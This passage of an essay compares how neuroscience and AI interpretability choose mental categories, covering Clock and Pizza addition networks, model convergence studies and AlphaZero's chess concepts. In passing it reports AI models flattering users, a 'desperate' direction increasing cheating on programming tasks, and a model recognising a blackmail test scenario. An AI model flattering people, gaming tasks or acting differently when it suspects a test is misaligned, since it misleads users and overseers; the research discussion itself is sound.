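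A realist could object that this method invents groups instead of discovering them. Francken replies that she does not want to assume that the mind has natural divisions, and that anyone who looks for the correct criteria in the brain will face the abstraction and boundary problems again. The second point is a good answer to people who think evidence about the brain alone can settle the criteria. She also argues that a single correct set of criteria would be incompatible with pluralism, but that is not a problem for a realist who rejects pluralism.

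In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu propose classifying cognitive capacities by how they develop. Biologists call a bat's wing, a human arm and a whale's flipper homologous because all three are versions of one inherited structure. Krickel and Goddu argue that two species share a cognitive capacity only if the same developmental mechanism produces it in both. The mechanism must be necessary for the capacity, and evolution must have conserved it.

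Krickel and Goddu give the example of human syntax and birdsong. Infants have to hear speech and young birds have to hear adult song, and both practise before they master it. Some of the neurons involved also have similar properties. But people can combine words into an unlimited range of new meanings, while birdsong is much more restricted. Krickel and Goddu say that researchers don't yet know enough about the two developmental mechanisms to decide whether syntax and birdsong are one capacity or two.

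Their proposal includes learning and the environment in the definition of a capacity, whereas a brain map would leave them out. But a common origin is a poor guide to present use. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper evolved from the same ancestral limb, yet nobody could work out how a bat flies by studying a flipper. Homology therefore seems better suited to comparing species than to predicting what an individual will do.

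### Hermann's map of the brain

Gessell doubts that any of this will lead to a single correct list of mental categories, and argues the point with a fictional neuroscientist. Hermann secretly believes that Immanuel Kant's psychology from the 1780s is correct. He scans people while they think about propositions, finds consistent activity for Kant's "faculty of judgment", and later adds behavioural studies. His colleagues can't fault the work, although his categories are incompatible with theirs.

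Poldrack imagined phrenologists with brain scanners to make a similar point about reliable results, but Hermann's success goes further because he replaces the whole vocabulary of psychology. Gessell therefore recommends instrumentalism, which treats mental categories as tools chosen for their usefulness. In a real case, a personality test developed in China includes traits such as "Ren Qing" (an orientation toward relationships) and "Face", which form a factor that other personality theories don't capture. Gessell suggests there may be no fact about whether Ren Qing is real.

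The story is less persuasive than it looks because Gessell stipulates that Hermann's evidence is as good as everyone else's. Real categories often do worse than their supporters expect. The case of patient K.F. contradicted the standard model of memory, and the laboratory tasks that Eisenberg and colleagues used to study self-regulation predicted almost nothing about people's lives. An instrumentalist can accept this and say that some categories are better tools than others. The remaining dispute is whether a very successful category is also true, and researchers can usually choose a word without settling it.

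### Beliefs and goals in AI

Researchers who study AI are divided along similar lines. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants them to look for states like belief and desire, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify these states. If a model's features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the full proposition is known, the model could be treating it as true, as a goal, or only as a supposition.

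Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods supply only parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, but the features they find are not always concepts. A "sycophancy" feature may indicate that a model is flattering someone without showing that it represents the idea of flattery, just as people can flatter without thinking about it. Probes can detect some propositions, but researchers need to know the right answers to train them, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals.

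Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude, and expects researchers to refine them into "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal. This definition avoids arguments about consciousness, but it is so broad that calling something a model's goal tells us little until we know what the model would do to achieve it. Chalmers also grants that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better than propositional attitudes do. He defends these attitudes because they give reasons people can understand and reveal patterns that a purely algorithmic description may miss.

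Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers should first study what models do in many contexts. They distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance can change with the stakes. A truth probe could detect either. To tell which, a researcher would have to change the stakes, hold the evidence fixed and see what the model does.

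Friedman and Duede take their approach partly from a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and other neuroscientists. It gives the example of fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces a much narrower signal. They then tested narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

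Friedman and Duede would vary a language model's instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues in which models answered political and moral questions, then read or argued about them and answered again. Both the models' stated views and their choices often changed.

This is a good reason not to call something a belief based on one probe. It is a weaker reason to give behaviour priority over probes, because a researcher could vary the stakes and read the probe each time. Behaviour can also mislead when a model recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did with the blackmail scenario.

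### Levels of explanation

Another proposal is to separate the questions that a mental word often combines. In the 1970s David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) adapts these levels to AI and adds a separate level for the basic operations, using the recall of facts as its example.

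| Level | Question | How a model might recall a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | What does the system do, and why? | Given "France" and "capital", it supplies "Paris" |
| Algorithm | What steps does it follow? | It raises the scores of words linked to France and of words linked to capitals, combines them and picks the highest |
| Basic operations | What are the steps made of? | A pattern in the input triggers stored information that goes with it |
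| Implementation | Which parts do this? | Attention layers, or layers that process each token separately |

Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a shared capacity. A model that tells animals from objects may have learned about animals, or only about the backgrounds in its training photographs. Even two models that share a capacity may use different algorithms. Researchers therefore need evidence about behaviour, capacity and algorithm, and can use what they learn about one to guide their study of another.

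Vilas and colleagues think many studies stop too early, after locating a part of a model that affects its output. For example, researchers located layers that carry factual information in a GPT model, but a later study found that intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suspect the earlier work misidentified what those layers do. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly finds that much interpretability research has concentrated on implementation. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar draw a related distinction between what a model's representations mean and what the model does with them.

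The levels make mental words safer to use. For example, saying that a model recalls facts can describe the problem it solves without implying that it has a memory module. But researchers still have to decide when two procedures count as the same algorithm, so the abstraction problem remains.

### Two networks that do the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide a test case in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. The networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. Two of them got every sum right but computed the answers differently.

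Both networks represent the numbers as points on circles. The first, which uses ordinary attention, adds the angles of the two points, much as a person moves the hand of a clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. The second gives every token the same attention weight and uses what they call the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

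If a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, each algorithm gives a possible answer c the score

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the Clock score is always 1, but the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
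|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7 because the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The trained network largely avoids this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it scored 91.4 per cent and the Clock network scored 100 per cent.

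Although these differences look like clear evidence of two mechanisms, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both networks follow the same, more abstract algorithm, which is related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone. Similarly, each unit in these networks responds to a rough group of possible answers, and the groups together single out the right one.

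*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also rejects the claim that the networks are fundamentally different. It shows that the disc of midpoints in the Pizza network is a flat projection of a doughnut-shaped surface and argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to arrive at outputs with a common shape.

Researchers can inspect every number in these networks, so the disagreement comes from the abstraction problem rather than missing data. Vilas and colleagues cite the networks as an example of different algorithms producing the same capacity. The other positions imply various names for what the networks share.

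| Position | Name for the shared capacity |
|---|---|
| Revision to fit mechanisms | "Clock addition" and "Pizza addition", or one name if the common algorithm is the right description |
| Replacement of mental terms | A new term based on what the networks do, in place of "addition" |
| Independence of psychology | "Modular addition" for both |
| Pluralism | One name for some purposes and two for others |
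| Khalidi | "Modular addition" for both, since they learned from the same kind of sums, though a similar network used to transpose music might have a different capacity |
| Francken's task groups | A name for the group of tasks that modular addition belongs to, with mechanism as one possible criterion |
| Krickel and Goddu | Undecided until someone compares how the two networks learned |
| Instrumentalism | Whichever name is most useful |
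| Chalmers | The same judgement about the sum, reached by different mechanisms |
| Friedman and Duede | No settled name until researchers have tested both networks in varied conditions |

There are only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can test both networks on every one. The networks give the same correct answers, but they differ in their scores and in how they perform after researchers remove part of a network. Without some of its circles, the Pizza network fails when the two numbers are certain distances apart, while the Clock network's accuracy does not depend on that distance.

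Pluralism handles this case best, because each description predicts something the others don't. An engineer who wants to know which sums will fail after damage needs to distinguish Clock from Pizza. McCracken and colleagues used the more abstract algorithm to predict that the number of different circular patterns a network learns would rise roughly with the logarithm of the range of numbers, and they found that it did in both types of network. For someone who only wants the right answer, "modular addition" is enough. "Arithmetic" would be too broad, because both networks have learned only to add two numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58.

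## How models differ from brains

The dispute over the two modular addition networks arose even though researchers had complete access to both. Nobody has had that kind of access to a brain. Models also differ from brains in where they come from, what they learn from, how quickly they change and how far people can design them. Each difference affects which of neuroscience's lessons apply to models.

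### Complete access

Neuroscientists record a few neurons at a time or a blurred average of many, and no two patients have the same injury. A researcher with a copy of a language model can record every activation, ablate a part, restore it, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy.

This removes the problems that came from scarce or inexact data. For four decades, researchers drew conclusions from a wrong estimate of the size of H.M.'s lesion, but anyone who ablates part of a model knows exactly what they removed. It is also easier to find out whether an active part matters. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

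Researchers have complete access to models but still have not agreed on categories. Vilas and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how to build or compare mechanistic explanations of models, although models are much easier to inspect than brains. Neuroscientists had a similar disappointment with connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a nervous system. Supporters expected regularities in the wiring to reveal how the brain produces cognition. Scientists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the map was not enough to explain the worm's behavior.

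Vilas and colleagues give two reasons for the disappointment. Parts of a nervous system rarely match cognitive functions one to one, and with so much data, researchers need assumptions to decide what to look for. Both reasons apply to models, and Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study had already shown that even perfect lesions can mislead a researcher who starts with the wrong list of functions. Missing data can't explain the difficulty in models, so they strengthen the lesson that better data alone won't settle which categories to use.

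### Several mechanisms for one task

Researchers often find that a language model uses several mechanisms to do a single task. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call these parallel mechanisms. When Claude 3.5, an older model, adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at around 92, another computes the last two digits, 95, and a third computes the last digit, 5. The last two digits alone would fit 95, 195 or 295, but the estimate rules out the larger numbers.

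The same model recalls facts in a similar way. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by making all sports more likely, including football. A second responds to the name by making basketball more likely and other sports less likely. Even the Othello model, with its tidy categories of "mine" and "theirs", seems to rely on many local rules. One rule applies only if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Other parts of the model track how late it is in the game and favour moves common at that stage.

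Parallel mechanisms can also compete. Some models contain a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can outweigh that circuit. These models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have a mechanism for logic.

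These findings weaken the rule that researchers should split a category when they find two mechanisms. Applied strictly, the rule would divide "addition" into at least three abilities, all used on the same sum. Parallel mechanisms are another reason why ablating one part of a model may change nothing.

Beckmann and Queloz think people look for simple principles because their working memory is limited, whereas a model can use a thousand crude rules. The contrast may be smaller than they suggest, because different brain structures can carry out the same function, and someone adding 36 and 59 may also estimate the total and check the last digit. But researchers can separate a model's mechanisms and measure what each contributes, which is much harder in a person.

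### Shared ancestry and shared data

Neuroscientists can learn about people from monkeys, and even from lampreys, because humans share ancestors with both. If two related species have the same circuit, they probably inherited it. Models from different companies usually have no common ancestor, but they have similar designs and are trained on much of the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from Wikipedia, collections of books and Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages.

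Some models literally descend from others. Companies usually make a chat model by training a base model further, so the chat model starts with the base model's weights. Krickel and Goddu's proposal to classify capacities by their origin suits models related in this way better than unrelated ones.

According to He and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability assumes that the same features and circuits appear across models. If so, a label that is correct for one model should help with others. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a bolder claim that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from text and another from images.

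The main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, an image model identified the ten most similar pictures, and a language model identified the ten most similar captions. If three of the ten matched, the overlap was 0.3. More capable language models overlapped more with image models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from.

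| Pictures to choose from | Overlap, ten nearest | Overlap, single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When there are few alternatives to match with a photograph of a car, both models may pick any other car. With millions of alternatives, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. The overlap was stable when the researchers compared a fixed percentage of the pictures instead of a fixed number. They concluded that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. When both models in a pair were trained on the same kind of data, their choices continued to match as the set grew.

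Other evidence for convergence came from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' similarity scores for every pair of inputs and gives a result between 0 and 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher scores even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that two models assign d unrelated random numbers to each of n inputs. Their CKA should be near zero, but it will average about

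d / (n + d)

which is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 numbers each. Real activations are less random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it also grows with the number of units. Deeper models gain a further advantage when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. The convergence measured by CKA largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were.

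However, the correction may remove too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match across layers can by itself eliminate a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. With a fixed layer instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. The paper also attributes at least part of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' overlap to the stricter test, since the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer together than the ten nearest of 1,024. Whether models converge on the same overall arrangement is therefore still unclear, but the evidence for shared neighbours and broad categories is stronger.

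### What agreement between models means

Models could agree because they have learned the same structure in the world, or because they had similar training. Li and colleagues tested the second explanation on small networks. They made images containing coloured shapes and digits, then trained pairs of networks on the same images, varying which features each network learned to name. One network might learn only the shape and the other only the digit, or both might learn the shape, digit and colour. Networks with more similar tasks developed more similar representations. In other experiments, networks that shared more training examples also developed more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when both the tasks and the examples overlapped.

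*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four larger language models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms. The models' agreement therefore seems better explained by which words occur together in text than by what the words mean.

Similar representations may also have little effect on what models do. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct.

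| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before that point | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |

The models encoded the problems similarly but produced their answers differently. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers also worked on other models, but was right only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers. The CKA scores call for caution because Usama and Chang did not apply Gröger and colleagues' correction, and untrained models scored high even though they had learned nothing.

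*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even a reliable match in structure would not settle what the structure represents. If two companies' models both have an "anger" direction, this supports the category much less than two independent discoveries would, because the models may have been trained on the same novels.

### Learning from human text

Training on human text makes it harder to apply mental words to language models. People often write about anger, so a model has to represent anger to predict their writing well. We should therefore expect to find the concept in any good language model, whether or not anger organises the model's own processing. Similarly, a historian needs the concept of the four humours to predict what a medieval doctor would write, although the humours play no part in how the historian's own body works.

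People also learn mental categories from language, and Barrett thinks this helps shape their emotions. But neuroscientists can compare people with animals, which don't learn these categories from language. Language models learn almost entirely from human text. Finding a folk category inside one therefore does little to answer Churchland's doubts about folk psychology, since a model of human writing would need the category even if it were false.

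Researchers could try to distinguish the two possibilities by ablating the "anger" direction while the model does a task that involves no people or emotions, such as sorting numbers. If the model then gave up sooner or chose a different method, the direction would affect more than the model's descriptions of people. The experiments in which the "desperate" direction increased cheating on programming tasks are some evidence for this. However, the model was writing as an AI assistant, so it may have been predicting what a desperate assistant would do.

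Another test would compare anger in a story with anger about the model's own situation. If a direction organises the model's own processing, it should affect the model's choices more in the second case. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used the same emotion vectors for whoever was speaking, which is consistent with the vectors representing concepts for describing people in general.

The most direct test would be to change the training text. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still matched subjects to verbs that were many words apart, so they can't have copied this from examples. Researchers could train a small model on text without descriptions of anger, then put it in situations that make people angry, such as repeated obstruction. If the familiar pattern of behaviour still appeared, it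 would need another explanation. Removing every description would be difficult, though, because people often express anger without naming it.

### Chess without human games

Researchers can also study a system that never learned from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses it to test whether networks develop human concepts only because they learn from human data.

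Researchers trained probes on AlphaZero's network for concepts ranging from a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the safety of the king. The probes could detect many of these concepts, often more accurately from the network's inner layers than from the board description it received as input, so the network was evidently computing relevant information. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

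Probes found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without human games, so such concepts can appear without human examples. But the probes showed only correlations, and they tested only for concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. Chess also makes agreement likely, because people and AlphaZero play by the same rules and with the same goal. Language models have no comparable constraint that would make them develop anger of their own.

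Concepts that people recognise may also cover only part of what a chess network does. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or may hold the familiar ones in a form the probes can't detect.

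Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the unfamiliar concepts directly. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before choosing a move. The researchers compared its activations along a continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, using as few of the network's units as possible. Such a direction might represent an idea that makes the first continuation better.

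Many directions can meet this condition by chance, so the researchers kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from example positions and it contained information missing from human games. They also strengthened concepts inside AlphaZero to check whether the network used them.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and afterwards tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions.

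The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary. Four people are too few to show how well the method works in general. The players could also have improved by getting used to the puzzles, or by learning AlphaZero's general style. Teaching players one concept and testing them on another would help rule this out.

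Still, the study supports Hewitt and colleagues' argument that machines can have useful concepts for which people have no word. The grandmasters learned from such concepts through examples, without needing words for them. Chess makes this unusually easy, because a strong program can check whether a move is good. There is no such check for whether someone has correctly understood a language model's concept of a good argument.

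### Whether labels survive a new model

Human brains have changed very little since William James divided the mind into categories, so a good category from 1890 could still be useful today. But developers often replace a language model within months. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, so researchers can't assume that labels for one model's features will fit its successor.

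One solution is to train a single autoencoder for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four small models from different developers. Each model had its own translation between its activations and a common list of features. On average, the shared autoencoder reconstructed 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate autoencoders. The researchers could then add a new model by training only its translation, leaving the features and their labels unchanged.

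*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with 32 features active at a time. When two models processed the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, or about 60 per cent of the features active in either model. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a model the autoencoder was not trained on.

These results make it more likely that labels can outlast a model, but some of the agreement comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues trained their autoencoder to reconstruct one model's activations from another's features, which favors features the models share. Their comparison of label quality also included only labels that had passed a test of clarity. A fixed list would miss any concept that only the new model has, so researchers would have to look for it in whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

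A feature's label can fit the same texts in a new model even though the feature affects behaviour differently. If steering with a feature labelled "desperate" led to cheating in one model, researchers would need to repeat the experiment in its successor before relying on the label. The rapid replacement of models therefore makes a detailed atlas of any one model less valuable. It also gives researchers a regular supply of new systems, which neuroscientists rarely have, for testing whether a category still makes correct predictions.

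### Designing a model to fit the words

Neuroscientists have to find categories that fit the brain, but developers can also change a model to fit their categories. Even ordinary training choices affect which mechanisms a model has. Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that learned modular addition with 113 numbers. It first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent because it had developed a general method, essentially the Clock algorithm.

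This happened only when the researchers used weight decay, which penalises large weights. In simple form, training then minimises

prediction error + λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

where each w is a weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A general method needs less from the weights than a long list of memorised sums, so the penalty favours the general method. Whether "addition" or "memorised answers" was the better description therefore depended partly on a setting the researchers had chosen.

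Developers could deliberately use the same approach to give a model, for example, a clear internal signal for uncertainty. They could add a term to the training objective that penalises the model whenever a probe for uncertainty disagrees with labelled examples. If this worked, the word "uncertainty" would match a part of the model because developers had built it that way. Hewitt and colleagues' new words are a limited step in this direction, since they leave the rest of the model unchanged.

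This possibility weakens the case for abandoning a category merely because it doesn't match anything in current models. If the category is useful, it might be worth building into the next model. The possibility also makes a match less informative. After such training, a good probe score would show that the training had worked, but the model might still decide how to answer without using the signal. To find out, developers would have to change the signal and check whether the model became more or less cautious on questions it had not seen in training.
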